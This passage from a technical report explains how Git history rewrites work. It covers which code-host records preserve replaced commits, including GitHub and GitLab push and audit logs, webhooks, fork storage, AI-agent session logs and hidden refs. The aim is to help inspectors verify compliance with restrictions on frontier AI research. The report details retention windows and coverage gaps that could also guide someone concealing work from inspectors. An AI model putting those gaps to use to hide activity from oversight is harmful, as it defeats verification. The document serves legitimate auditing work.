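# Server-side and third-party records that survive the rewriting of repository history

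## How Git history is rewritten and why traces remain

Git is a version control system that records the successive states of a set of files so that developers can see who changed what and when. The files and their recorded history make up a repository. Each developer usually works in a full copy on their own machine and exchanges changes with colleagues through a shared copy on a code host, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that a vendor or the developers' employer runs. Git also lets developers replace recorded history, and a developer with enough permissions can replace the history in the shared copy too. Logs and older copies, on the code host and in other companies' systems, may still show the original history.

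The possibility of rewriting matters to anyone who relies on a repository as evidence. Suppose a law or an international agreement forbids certain AI research (restricted research), and an inspector with authority to check compliance asks a lab (an organisation that develops frontier AI systems) for its code. The lab hands over a repository in which every entry follows from the one before, the dates run in order, and Git's integrity check finds no errors. All of that would be equally true if someone had removed a month of forbidden experiments the week before. The inspector can't tell from the repository alone whether it once contained something else, and has to look for records that a rewrite would not have changed.

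Researchers have proposed restrictions of this kind as part of an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that controls on chips alone would therefore let algorithmic research continue. Monitoring chips is also a poor way to find that research. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s (a common AI chip) to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The code for such an experiment still has to be stored somewhere, and an established lab will normally keep it in a repository.

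Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Interviews and whistleblowers depend on people who saw the work. If AI agents write most of the code, fewer people will have seen any given experiment, and verification will have to rely more on the records the agents' work generates. Automated review of a lab's code, one of the mechanisms Scher catalogues, also depends on records, because it can only flag code that is still in the repository.

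### What a commit hash covers

Git stores files and their history as objects. Its data model documentation describes four types, three of which matter here. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree represents a directory and lists the names and IDs of the blobs and trees inside it. A commit records the state of the whole project at one moment. It contains the ID of the top-level tree, the IDs of its parent commits (none for the first commit, two or more for a merge, and usually one otherwise), an author and a committer with a time for each, and a message. The developer's computer supplies both times, so neither is independent evidence of when the work took place. A ref is a name, such as a branch or tag, that points to a commit.

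An object's ID is a cryptographic hash of its type and contents. A hash is a short string that a function computes from data. Any change to the data gives a different string, and nobody can in practice work back from the string to the data. For a commit, the inputs are roughly these:

commit hash = H(tree hash, parent hashes, author and time, committer and time, message)

Objects never change once Git has created them, so a developer who "edits" a commit really creates a new one beside the old.

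Take a repository with four commits. The first sets up the project, the second adds a training script, the third adds a test and the fourth corrects the documentation. The developer then rewords the message of commit 2 and touches nothing else. With invented hashes, cut to four characters, the result looks like this:

| Commit | Old hash | Old parent | New hash | New parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
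| 1. Set up project | a1f3 | none | a1f3 | none |
| 2. Add training script | b72c | a1f3 | e905 | a1f3 |
| 3. Add test | c48d | b72c | f61a | e905 |
| 4. Correct documentation | d05e | c48d | 9b37 | f61a |

The new message gives commit 2 a new hash. Commit 3 has the same files and message as before, but its hash is computed partly from its parent's hash, so it changes too, as does commit 4's. Commit 1 keeps its hash because a commit's hash depends on its ancestors, not its descendants. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "snowball effect" because if a million commits had followed the altered one, they would all have new hashes. The tree hashes stay the same here, since no file changed. If the developer had deleted the training script from commit 2 onwards, the trees of commits 2 to 4 would also differ, but the blobs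 of the untouched files would keep their IDs. Someone who has both versions can therefore work out exactly what the rewrite altered.

Suppose an inspector finds d05e in a build log from another company. If the lab's repository contains d05e, then commits 1 to 4 are unchanged, because the last hash depends on everything before it. If d05e is missing, either someone replaced part of the history or the inspector has not received every branch. The inspector needs at least one hash from outside the repository, because the new chain ending in 9b37 is just as internally consistent as the old one.

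A change of hash function may complicate such comparisons in future. New repositories use SHA-1 by default, but Git plans to make SHA-256 the default in version 3.0, according to its list of upcoming changes. That version had no planned release date as of April 2026. Converting an existing repository to SHA-256 would give every commit a new hash, so an inspector would need a table pairing old hashes with new ones to match commits to older logs.

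### The common kinds of rewrite

The smallest rewrite is an amend, which replaces the latest commit with a new one that has the same parent. An interactive rebase lets a developer reorder, squash, edit or drop commits within a range (GitHub, *Highlights from Git 2.54*, 2026). Squashing combines several commits into one, which removes the intermediate versions from the branch even where the final files are identical. Filtering uses a tool such as git-filter-repo to remove a file, or replace a piece of text, in every commit in the history where it occurs.

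All of these rewrites happen in the developer's local copy. To change the shared copy, the developer needs a force push, which removes commits from the branch on the code host. Code hosts let administrators block force pushes to chosen branches.

Most rewriting is tidying up. Developers squash several false starts into one readable commit before colleagues look at it, and they filter out passwords that they committed by mistake. Git's developers keep making rewriting easier. Git 2.54, released in April 2026, introduced an experimental command that rewords or splits an old commit without a rebase, and GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.55.0?* (2026) describes an addition that folds new changes into an existing commit. Rapaport and colleagues found altered histories in about 1.1% of the public repositories they examined, and traced 37.57% of all alterations to pull request branches, where a developer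 proposes changes for review. Some teams routinely rewrite such branches.

So a rewrite alone is not a sign of wrongdoing, and an inspector who treated every rewrite as suspect would spend most of the inspection on cleaned-up pull requests. An inspector could reasonably ask about a force push to a lab's main branch, because rewriting a branch that other people build on puts their copies out of sync, which gives teams a practical reason to avoid it. Even then, the reason may be harmless, such as removing a leaked password. The figures also come from public code, and habits inside a lab's private repositories could be quite different.

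### What happens to the replaced commits

A force push moves a ref without deleting the commits that the ref used to lead to. In the example, the branch now points to 9b37, while b72c, c48d and d05e remain in storage as unreachable commits, meaning that they can't be found by following parents from any current ref. Anyone who has access to the storage and knows a commit's hash can still retrieve the whole commit.

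Deletion comes later, through garbage collection, the housekeeping process that removes objects nothing refers to any more. On a developer's machine the reflog delays it. The reflog is a local log in which Git notes every movement of a branch, with the commit hash and the time. Git's documentation of garbage collection gives these defaults:

- Git removes reflog entries after 90 days.
- If an entry's commit is not reachable from the branch's current tip, which is the usual case after an amend or rebase, Git removes the entry after 30 days.
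- Git deletes unreachable objects once two weeks have passed since it last wrote them.

The 30-day reflog period and the two-week pruning period can overlap. The two weeks count from the last time Git wrote the object, so they may run out while the reflog entry still protects the commit. With default settings, a replaced commit can therefore disappear from the developer's machine after about 30 days at the earliest. It often lasts longer, partly because Git deletes nothing until housekeeping runs and partly because it keeps whatever a recent object depends on. For example, an unreachable commit from last week preserves its older unreachable ancestors and their files.

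The newest versions of Git probably keep unreachable objects even longer. Git 2.54 changed the default method for manual maintenance from full garbage collection to "geometric" repacking, which merges storage files step by step. According to Git's documentation, the new method still expires reflog entries, but it gathers and expires unreachable objects only when it would repack the entire repository anyway. GitHub and GitLab had both run geometric repacking in production for a long time before this change was proposed, according to Git's *builtin/maintenance* patch series.

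Users can set each of these periods to anything from immediate deletion to indefinite retention, so an inspector has to ask how a particular machine was configured. Git never shares reflogs with the code host, and an ordinary clone over the network copies only what the refs lead to. A lab may have innocent reasons for supplying a fresh clone, but that clone will contain neither the original reflog nor the unreachable commits, which exist only in the original storage.

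Unreachable commits can accumulate on a code host for years. GitHub's *Scaling Git's garbage collection* (2022) explains that the company does not normally remove unreachable data, with exceptions mostly for passwords and keys. When its engineers did clean up the repository for GitHub's own main codebase, each copy shrank from nearly 60 million objects to 11.8 million. The surplus included years of force-pushed commits and test merges. GitHub first put the expired objects into a separate "limbo" repository so that it could restore any it still needed. This account is four years old and describes one vendor, and a lab that runs its own code host can choose a stricter policy.

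### The path of one commit through a lab's systems

Unreachable commits are only one kind of trace. By the time a developer replaces a commit, several other systems have usually copied information from it. How an inspector can use each trace depends on what the system copied.

A content record preserves the commit's files or changes, so the inspector can read what was there. A hash record preserves only the commit hash, which doesn't show what the code did. The inspector can use it to check whether that commit is still in the repository and, if the lab later produces a copy, to confirm that the copy is genuine. An event record shows only that something happened at a certain time, such as a push or a build, so the inspector can do little more with it than ask the lab about the event.

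If a developer adds a training script in commit b72c and amends that commit before pushing it anywhere, the original normally leaves traces only on the developer's machine and in any backups of it. Git stores the original content there, and the reflog holds the commit's hash and the time.

When the developer pushes, the code host receives the full content. It may also write a push record, a hash record showing who moved which ref from a1f3 to b72c and when. A broader activity log may keep only the event, for instance that a certain employee pushed to a certain repository at 14:05.

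A reviewer who downloads the branch creates another complete copy of it on a machine the author doesn't control. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that commits removed by a force push may stay accessible in such clones, in forks (separate copies of the repository on the code host) and through pull requests. A reviewer who only reads the change in a browser leaves fewer traces. Review comments often quote a few lines of code and so preserve part of the content, while a notification email may mention only that someone asked for a review.

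The push also triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests the code. The CI machine downloads the content but typically discards it when the job ends. The build log remains, with the hash, the times and whatever the tests printed. The CI vendor's billing data may record only that a machine ran for twelve minutes that afternoon.

If the build succeeds, CI may upload the result to an artifact registry, a store for packages and container images. A Python package usually preserves part of the commit's content because it includes the source files as plain text, while a compiled program preserves it only in a translated form that is much harder to read. The registry has the commit hash only if the build process wrote it into a label or a provenance attestation, a signed statement of the artifact's source commit and build process.

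Backups are the last place b72c may survive. A copy of the code host's disks contains the commit's full content, even if it was already unreachable when the backup ran. A backup made by cloning the repository contains it only if a ref still led to it at the time. If the developer pushed b72c in the morning and replaced it with e905 by the afternoon, a nightly clone will have missed it, and the CI log may be the only place outside the code host where its hash still appears.

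## Push records and audit logs kept by the code host

A code host usually records every push in several places, and these records differ in what they contain and how long they last. The most useful ones include the commit hashes from before and after the push, while others show only that somebody pushed something.

### What the server writes when a push arrives

At the start of a push, the server sends the developer's Git client a list of its refs and the commit each one points to. The client sends back the new objects and, for each ref that should move, an instruction containing the old hash, the new hash and the ref's name. The server stores the objects, checks that the user may make the change, and moves the ref.

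Git can do all of this without recording who the user was. Code hosts add their own logging, and because users have to log in, a code host can put an account name beside each change. GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that customers run on their own machines, has a push log for every repository. According to GitHub's *Viewing push logs*, an entry shows:

- the user who started the push
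- whether it was a force push
- the branch
- the protocol, such as SSH or HTTPS
- the IP address the push came from
- the Git client
- the commit hashes before and after the push

Only site administrators, who run the server, can open this log. The server stores it in a file called "audit_log" alongside the repository's data. The name is confusing because GitHub also has an organisation-wide audit log with quite different contents. The file isn't part of the project's Git history, so a clone won't include it and an inspector has to ask for it separately.

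### What one force push entry proves

Take the four-commit repository from earlier, where the main branch led to d05e. A developer rewords the message of the second commit and force-pushes the new history, which ends in 9b37. An invented entry for that push might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 March 2026, 16:40 UTC |
| User | mchen |
| Force push | Yes |
| Branch | main |
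| Protocol | SSH |
| IP address | 10.20.4.17 |
| Git client | git/2.54.0 |
| Hash before | d05e |
| Hash after | 9b37 |

GitHub's list of fields doesn't mention the time, but users can filter the repository's activity by period, so the server must record one.

An inspector learns, without seeing any code, that main pointed to d05e until 16:40 and to 9b37 afterwards. A complete history ending in d05e must also have existed on the lab's server that afternoon, because Git normally refuses a push that would leave ancestor commits missing.

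The force push flag shows that 9b37 doesn't descend from d05e, so at least one commit, d05e, is no longer on main. A Git client has no standard way to report that the user typed a force option, so the server has to compare the two histories. The flag therefore describes what happened to the branch, whatever the developer intended.

The entry doesn't reveal how many other commits went with it or what they contained. Here the developer only reworded a message, but the entry would have the same form if they had removed a month of experiments. The inspector's next step is to ask the lab for d05e. If the lab produces it, the inspector can use the hash to confirm that it is genuine, then compare the two histories. If the lab can't produce it, the inspector still has a specific missing commit to ask about, along with a time and an account name. This assumes that nobody has edited the log, which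 is on a server the lab may run.

Searching only for force pushes would miss some rewrites. Someone can delete a branch and create a new one with the same name, which the server records as a deletion and a creation. Git uses a row of zeros as the hash of a ref that doesn't exist, so if the old branch pointed to d05e and the new one points to 9b37, the first entry goes from d05e to zeros and the second from zeros to 9b37. Teams often delete and recreate branches for ordinary reasons, but an inspector still needs to compare the two nonzero hashes because the new branch may have a different history.

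### The pusher and the author

A commit names an author and a committer, but Git takes those names from settings on the developer's machine and does not verify them. The code host identifies the pusher separately, from the SSH key, password or access token used to log in. The pusher and the author often differ for innocent reasons, such as when a developer merges a colleague's branch and pushes the result.

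The invented entry therefore shows that someone with mchen's credentials replaced the history of main, but not who wrote the dropped commits. The inspector needs the commits themselves for evidence of authorship, and even their author fields are unverified.

Credentials don't always identify one person. Automated jobs may push with a deploy key, which is an SSH key that belongs to a repository rather than a user, or with an account that a whole team shares. When GitHub can't identify a user, it fills the sender field in the messages it sends to other systems with a placeholder account called "ghost". GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* warns developers not to assume that the field always identifies the person responsible. An inspector who finds a deploy key can look for its fingerprint, a short identifier computed from the key. GitHub says it records the fingerprint when somebody adds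 a key, along with the account that added it. That person may not have used the key, but they should know what it was for.

### Git's own log and GitLab's records

Git can keep a reflog on a server as well as on a developer's machine. By default, it keeps one only for repositories that have a working copy of the files. The shared repository on a server normally has no working copy, so an administrator has to turn the reflog on. Each entry records the old and new hashes, a time, a name and email address, and a short note, but no IP address. The name is weaker evidence than the one in GitHub's push log, because Git takes it from the settings of the program that moves the ref. On a server, that program may run under a single system account for every user.

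By default, the reflog entries that show a rewrite also expire sooner than the others, after 30 days instead of 90. Deleting a branch normally deletes its reflog too.

For its activity pages, GitLab stores a push event with the user, the branch, the number of commits and the commit hashes at either end of the push. This record is much like an entry in GitHub's push log. GitLab also has a separate system of audit events, which customers use mainly for security. According to GitLab's *Audit event types*, GitLab saves most of these events to its database for Premium and Ultimate customers, and Ultimate customers can also have all types of event sent to outside storage.

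GitLab has a separate audit event type for Git operations. Its *Audit event schema* says GitLab can send an event whenever a signed-in user pushes, pulls or clones over SSH or HTTPS. An older version of the documentation, *Audit event streaming on Git operations*, adds that GitLab captures nothing for users who aren't signed in, such as someone downloading a public project. This matters little for a lab's private code, which nobody should be able to download without signing in.

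Records of clones and pulls can help an inspector find machines that may still hold d05e, such as the computer of a colleague who cloned the repository on the morning of 12 March. GitHub records clones and fetches too, but GitHub's *Investigation tools* notes that the audit log doesn't record people reading code in a browser, so the log can't show everyone who saw the old version.

### The activity view, the audit log and webhooks

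Customers of GitHub's cloud service can't open the server's files because they don't run the server. They can instead use the activity view, a page in each repository that lists pushes, merges, force pushes, and branch creations and deletions. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes filters for branch, user, period and type of activity, so an inspector can list every force push to main. Each item shows the authenticated user and links to a comparison of the code before and after the change. That comparison may show the content of the replaced commits, as long as GitHub still has them.

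Anyone with read access to the repository can use the activity view. A lab could therefore give an inspector a read-only account, and the inspector could look through the pushes without anyone preparing an export. GitHub advises investigators to use the view for orientation and says it is less complete than a raw audit log export.

The audit log covers a whole organisation or enterprise, and only its owners or administrators can open it. It has a wider scope than the activity view but records much less about each push. In April 2026, the fields that GitHub listed for a push event included the time, user, repository, access token, client and protocol, but not the branch, the commit hashes or whether the push was forced. Going by that list, an inspector can't tell from the audit log whether a user rewrote main or fixed a typo on a side branch.

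Some other audit log events contain more. When an administrator overrides a branch protection rule, the listed fields include the branch and the hashes before and after. They also include these when GitHub rejects an attempt to update a protected branch, so the log can show a failed force push. GitHub also logs changes to the setting that allows force pushes on a branch. If a lab normally blocks them on main, and someone allows them at 16:30 and blocks them again at 16:45, an inspector has a good reason to ask what happened in between, though the answer may well be harmless.

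GitHub's audit log also records commit hashes in events unrelated to pushes. When code scanning, a service that searches code for security flaws, raises a new alert, the log records the alert with a commit hash and a ref. If a scan found a flaw in b72c, the log may contain that hash long after a developer has replaced the commit. An inspector with the whole log can search it for anything that looks like a commit hash and check each one against the repository.

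A webhook is a message that the code host sends to another system when something happens. Customers use webhooks to start a build or post a note in a chat channel after a push, for example. GitHub's message for a push contains the ref, the hashes before and after the push, a force push flag and a description of up to 2,048 of the pushed commits. Each description normally includes the commit's message, its tree hash and the names of the files it changed.

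After mchen's force push, the message would list the new commits, e905, f61a and 9b37. It would refer to the dropped commits only through the "before" hash, d05e. But GitHub also sent messages when developers first pushed those commits, so a receiving system that stored every message would have b72c's description and tree hash. The inspector could match that tree hash with e905's and conclude, without either version of the code, that the rewrite did not change the files.

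Webhook records also have gaps. GitHub doesn't deliver messages larger than 25 MB. It creates no push events when someone pushes more than 5,000 branches at once, and none for tags when someone pushes more than three at once. Few pushes exceed these limits, but a team moving a whole repository to GitHub could easily exceed the one on tags.

GitHub can also sign each message with a secret it shares with the receiver, so that the receiver can check that the message is genuine. The signature is weaker evidence for an inspector, because the receiver could have produced it with the same secret. It adds almost nothing if the lab received the message, and if an outside company did, the inspector has to trust that company's storage.

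The table compares the four GitHub records.

| Record | Hashes before and after | Marks force pushes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push log (self-hosted server) | Yes | Yes | Site administrators |
| Activity view | Yes, in the linked comparison | Yes | Anyone with read access |
| Push event in the audit log | Not listed | Not listed | Organisation owners or enterprise administrators |
| Push webhook | Yes | Yes | Whoever runs the receiving system |

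For public repositories GitHub also publishes a feed of events, which outside archives collect, but a lab's sensitive code is unlikely to be public.

### How long the records last

According to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*, the audit log on its cloud service covers the last 180 days, except for Git events (pushes, clones and fetches), which last seven days. The browser page shows only the last three months unless the user enters a date range, so an inspector viewing it on an administrator's screen may see only half of the available log. Git events don't appear on that page, and owners have to get them through an export, an API or a stream to outside storage. GitHub says customers on its Free and Team plans can't view Git events in any form.

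Suppose the lab uses the cloud service and the inspector arrives on 1 June, 81 days after the force push of 12 March. The audit log's entry for the push expired around 19 March. If an administrator changed the force push setting or overrode a protection rule on the afternoon of the push, the log entry for that action should remain until about 8 September. The inspector may find the circumstances of the push in the audit log but need the activity view or a stored webhook message for a record of the push itself.

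These periods describe what customers can see, and GitHub may keep other copies for longer. Until May 2023, customers had to contact GitHub's support staff to see a repository's pushes, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023). GitHub therefore kept push records that customers couldn't open themselves, so an inspector with legal authority would have reason to ask GitHub for records as well as the lab.

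GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, written for version 3.17, states that a self-hosted server keeps audit logs indefinitely unless an enterprise owner sets a retention period. If the owner sets one, the server permanently removes older entries from its disk. The server logs Git events only after the owner turns them on, and GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* states that this option appears only if the retention period is finite. The reason may be the large number of Git events and the storage they need, which GitHub warns about.

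A lab that keeps its audit log forever will therefore have no pushes in that log, and a lab that records pushes there will eventually delete older entries. Neither choice is suspicious. The push log is a separate file, so it should contain the pushes in both cases. GitHub's pages on the push log and the activity view give no retention period for either, so an inspector has to find the oldest entry on the server and ask why the record starts there.

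### Copies in outside storage

Customers who want to keep audit data for longer can have GitHub continuously stream copies of new entries to a storage or monitoring system of their choice. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* lists destinations including Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and the monitoring services Splunk and Datadog. The stream carries both audit events and Git events, and customers can keep them for as long as they like. A lab with a working stream could show an inspector pushes from years ago that GitHub's own log dropped after a week.

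GitHub's audit log stream starts when the customer enables it and doesn't include earlier activity. GitHub's *Prepare for a security incident* strongly recommends enabling it before an incident, because an investigation otherwise faces large gaps, especially in Git activity. The stored copy therefore can't show an inspector anything from before the lab enabled streaming. An agreement on restricted research could require labs to enable it from the first day.

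A pause in the stream can leave a hole. GitHub holds entries for seven days while a stream is paused and sends them when it resumes. After a longer pause the stream restarts from one week before the present, and after a pause of three weeks or more it restarts from the present with nothing from the interval. The losses work out as follows:

| Length of pause | What the stored copy lacks |
|---|---|
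| 5 days | Nothing |
| 10 days | The first 3 days |
| 20 days | The first 13 days |
| 25 days | All 25 days |

The destination can have a stricter limit. Datadog accepts entries only up to 18 hours old, so a two-day pause in streaming could lose about 30 hours of them. GitHub also checks each stream every 24 hours and emails the enterprise owners if one is misconfigured. The owners then have six days to fix it before entries start to go missing.

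Streams can also contain duplicates, because GitHub promises to deliver each event at least once and may deliver some twice when there is network trouble. If a stream shows 41 pushes on a day when the push log shows 40, the most likely explanation is a duplicate. Audit log entries include a document identifier, which should help the inspector spot duplicates before counting.

Even a stream without gaps has only the limited push entries described above. It would show that mchen pushed to the repository at 16:40 on 12 March, but not which commits were involved, according to GitHub's published list of fields. The inspector has to get the hashes from the push log, the activity view or a webhook. The stream can be used to check that the push log is complete, because every push in the stream should also appear in the log.

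### Records of work by AI agents

If AI agents write much of a lab's code, an inspector will want to know which changes came from an agent, who gave it the task and what the instructions were. GitHub has added records for its own coding assistant, Copilot. In the audit log, the actor_is_agent field marks actions performed by an AI agent. The agent_session_id field identifies the session in which the agent carried out a task, and a user field records who started the session. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the usual 180-day retention period for these entries.

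GitHub's list of events from April 2026 includes the actor_is_agent field for actions such as opening a pull request or submitting a review, but not for pushes. An inspector may therefore have to infer from a later pull request that an agent made a push.

Commits by Copilot's cloud agent also record their origin, listing the agent as author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Since March 2026, each commit message has ended with a link to the session log, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains. An inspector can follow that link to see why the agent made a change.

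GitHub calls the link from an agent commit to its session log permanent, but the link is part of the commit message, so a rewrite can remove it. A developer who squashes ten agent commits into one and writes a new message may unintentionally drop all ten links. The session logs don't depend on the commits and can remain on GitHub after the links are gone. An inspector should therefore ask the code host for a list of sessions rather than rely on the links in the current history. It is also worth asking how long GitHub keeps the session logs.

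In July 2026 GitHub released a preview of a much more detailed record, which gives customers the session data itself, including prompts, responses and the agent's use of tools. GitHub says the data covers the cloud agent, the Copilot command-line tool, Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio and partner editors such as those from JetBrains. It therefore includes prompts that developers type into Copilot on their own machines, which would leave no trace in the repository or the push log. Customers can stream the data to outside storage or fetch the last 48 hours on request.

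Each record holds either a request or a response, with the time, the user's ID and the text. GitHub cuts the text if the record would exceed 1 MB, and marks it as truncated. If a developer asked Copilot to design a forbidden training experiment, the stream could hold the request and the code that Copilot wrote, even if the developer never committed any of it. But the documented fields don't include a repository or a commit hash, so an inspector would have to compare times and users or search the text to connect a session with a commit.

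The coverage has several limits:

- A customer has to switch the feature on, and it is open only to enterprises on GitHub's cloud service whose employees use accounts that the enterprise manages.
- A customer that relies on the 48-hour option and saves nothing will have only two days of data.
- Coding agents from other companies don't appear, unless a developer uses them through Copilot.
- Agents that a lab builds and runs on its own machines don't appear either.

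The last gap is probably the largest for this purpose. An organisation that develops frontier AI systems has good reason to use its own models for coding, and it can run them without sending prompts to GitHub. When such an agent pushes code with a developer's SSH key, the push log shows an ordinary push by that developer. If the lab gives each agent its own account, the log separates agents from people, but it still doesn't contain the agents' instructions, which the inspector would have to get from the lab's own systems.

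GitLab's audit events can record which person is behind an AI agent's actions. GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples* describes events for the start of an agent session and for each use of a tool, with extra fields that identify that person. If a person performs the action and an automated account only takes part, for instance as a reviewer, GitLab attributes the event to the person and omits the extra fields. An inspector who searches only for events with those fields would find what agents did on someone's behalf but miss actions that people took with an agent involved.

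## Replaced commits and review records kept by the code host

The push log entry for mchen's force push gives the inspector the hash d05e, but the inspector still needs the commit itself. Code hosts create many refs besides branches and tags, some to keep review pages and build histories working after a developer changes a branch. These refs protect replaced commits from garbage collection. Code hosts may also store a repository together with its forks, so a commit missing from one copy can survive because of another.

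A commit that a hidden ref points to is technically reachable, but a developer looking through the branches and tags won't find it, and neither will an inspector who has only an ordinary clone.

### GitHub's shared storage for forks

GitHub stores a repository, its forks and the forks of those forks as a repository network with one shared store of objects, although each fork looks like a separate repository to its users. Each repository in the network has its own refs, but GitHub needs only one copy of a commit that several of them contain.

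GitHub shares objects between forks mainly to save storage space. According to *Cross-fork object sharing in git (is not a bug)*, a post on a blog site for Linux kernel developers, the kernel's repository took up roughly 3 GB and had about 41,100 forks on GitHub. Storing each fork separately would have taken about 125 TB.

Because forks share storage, anyone who can read one repository in the network and knows a commit's hash can open the commit there, even if someone pushed it to a different fork. GitHub then displays a banner explaining that the commit isn't on any branch of this repository and may come from a fork. Blocking access would be harder, because the server would have to search a fork's whole history to find out whether a file belongs to it, and a handful of such requests could overload the server. Git later gained an index that makes this check fast for commits, which is why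 GitHub can show the banner.

The post argues that none of this is a security bug, because cloning or pulling still transfers only the objects that belong to the chosen repository. An inspector who wants to see commits from other forks therefore has to open them by hash on the website or get access to the storage itself.

Forks of a lab's private repository also disappear for ordinary reasons. GitHub deletes a person's forks when they lose access to the original repository, for example when they leave the lab, though any clones on their own machines remain. So an inspector shouldn't read much into a missing fork, but may still want to ask whether the shared storage contains the commits that the former employee pushed to the fork.

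### Truffle Security's demonstrations

In 2024 the security company Truffle Security tested how shared storage affects deleted code. *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, by Joe Leon of Truffle Security, describes three demonstrations.

The researchers forked a public repository, committed data to the fork and then deleted the fork. They could still open the commit through the original repository. They also looked at three frequently forked public repositories of a large AI company and found 40 working API keys (passwords that programs use) in commits from deleted forks. Developers had apparently pasted a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the fork.

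To test what happens when the original is deleted, the researchers created a public repository, let another account fork it, and committed more data that the fork never copied. After they deleted the original, the later commits were still accessible through the fork, because GitHub had made the fork the new root of the network. Leon had found the same problem in a real case a week earlier. A large technology company had published a private key by mistake and deleted the whole repository when he reported it, but he could still open the commit through a fork.

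The third demonstration started with a private repository and a private fork of it. The researchers committed extra features to the fork and then made the original public. Anyone who knew the hashes could then read the commits made in the fork before the change. Later commits to the fork stayed private, because GitHub splits the fork network in two when the original becomes public. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility* describes the same behaviour. If a lab developed internal code and an open-source tool in one fork network, an inspector could therefore find some of the internal code through the tool's public repository.

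Leon reported the findings to GitHub and writes that GitHub designed the behaviour intentionally. He accepts that GitHub documents it openly, but complains that most users think deletion destroys data and that a private repository is a security boundary. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked passwords, notes that people had already reported these behaviours to GitHub in 2018.

The behaviour probably still holds in 2026. Truffle Security has since updated Leon's article with a note about a tool that finds such commits, but the article mentions no fix. GitHub's current documentation, in *Troubleshooting commits*, describes commits that users can see on GitHub but can't find in a clone after someone deletes or force-pushes a branch. This evidence is indirect, but an inspector who plans to rely on shared storage can check the behaviour in a few minutes by repeating the three demonstrations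 with a test repository.

### Pull request refs and cached pages

GitHub also creates a ref for each pull request, so that reviewers can see the proposed change after the author deletes the branch. Users can't move these refs. When someone rewrites a repository and force-pushes everything, GitHub rejects the updates to the pull request refs, so they still point to the old commits.

Suppose a colleague of mchen's opened a pull request in February from a branch that started at c48d. The pull request's ref leads to the colleague's own commits and from there to c48d, b72c and a1f3. This ref didn't move when mchen rewrote main in March, so the original commit with the training script is still in the repository under its old hash. The ref doesn't lead to d05e, which came after c48d. In a busy repository, most pull requests that colleagues opened after a given commit preserve it this way, whatever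 the pull requests were about.

An ordinary clone leaves these refs out, so an inspector should ask for a mirror clone, which copies every ref the server offers.

A pull request's ref follows the latest push to its branch, so after a force-push it no longer leads to the old version. GitGuardian points out that the pull request page still mentions the replaced commits. GitHub may also still show them as cached pages that anyone with access to the repository can open by hash. The security company Neodyme confirmed this in *Hidden GitHub Commits and How to Reveal Them* and added that push events can supply the hashes.

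### GitLab's keep-around refs

GitLab's *Gitaly development guidelines* list hidden refs for merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), pipelines (CI runs) and deployments. The longest-lasting hidden refs are keep-around refs, each of which points to one commit and has that commit's hash in its name. GitLab states that the commits behind its hidden refs remain even if users delete branches or force-push.

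A keep-around ref saves the named commit and all its ancestors. GitLab creates one for, among others:

- the commits at either end of a merge request's changes, each time someone pushes a new version
- a commit that someone comments on
- the commit that a pipeline runs on
- the commit that the branch pointed to before the push that started the pipeline

The last of these matters most for a rewritten main branch. If mchen's force push had gone to a GitLab server with CI, it would normally have started a pipeline on 9b37. According to the list in GitLab's *Stop creating keep-around refs*, GitLab would then have created refs for both 9b37 and the previous commit, d05e, so the force push itself would have made the server keep the entire old history.

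Users can't see, fetch or delete keep-around refs, so even a mirror clone won't contain them. On a self-hosted server, an administrator can produce a report of every keep-around ref in a project and every commit hash in the project's database records. GitLab's *Keep-around orphaned reference Rake task* describes the report as a spreadsheet that lists the type of reference, the commit hash and, where known, the source, such as a pipeline. An inspector who has no hash can ask for this report and look up each listed commit.

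GitLab wants fewer of these refs because large numbers of refs slow Git down. Its *Keep-around ref usage guidelines* report that its main development repository had accumulated about 1.2 GB of refs. In July 2024 the company set up a working group to remove refs that are no longer needed, and it lists a retention policy among its future goals. An inspector should therefore check how the lab's version of GitLab behaves and not assume that it keeps everything.

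GitLab also shares storage between forks, but differently from GitHub. When someone first forks a repository on a self-hosted server, GitLab copies all of its objects into an object pool that the original and its forks share. GitLab's *Housekeeping* explains that the server never deletes unreachable objects from a pool, because a fork might need them. Each fork stores its own new commits separately, so deleting a fork probably deletes the commits that existed only there. GitLab updates the pool from the original only at intervals, so a commit that a developer pushes and quickly replaces may never enter it.

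### Versions of a change on GitLab and Gerrit

An inspector needs the earlier versions of a change to find out what a developer tried before squashing it. GitLab saves a numbered version of a merge request each time someone pushes to its branch. GitLab's *Merge request diff versions* gives the example of a branch with four commits but only three versions, because the developer pushed two of the commits together. Users can compare any two versions on the merge request page. Patrick Bajao explains in a change to GitLab's code that, fourteen days after someone merges or closes a merge request, GitLab deletes the ref that points to its latest commit and ensures that a keep-around ref exists for that commit. The commit stays in storage, but a mirror clone made after the deletion may not include it.

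Gerrit is a code review system that developers can run on their own servers. It treats each commit under review as a change, identified by a Change-Id that is normally part of the commit message. When the author amends the commit and uploads it again with the same Change-Id, Gerrit stores the new commit as another numbered "patch set" of that change. According to Gerrit's *Patch Sets*, only the latest patch set goes into the repository's main history, but users can still open and compare the earlier ones.

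Gerrit gives every patch set its own ref. For example, the third patch set of change 4217 has the ref refs/changes/17/4217/3, where 17 is the last two digits of the change number. An inspector who receives these refs can find the Change-Id of a commit on main and then read every uploaded version in order. Gerrit also lets an author reuse a Change-Id for a completely new commit, for example to continue the same discussion with a different approach. The earliest patch set may therefore have no code in common with the final one.

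The table shows what an inspector can recover after a squash.

| Code host | When a new version begins | What an inspector can recover |
|---|---|---|
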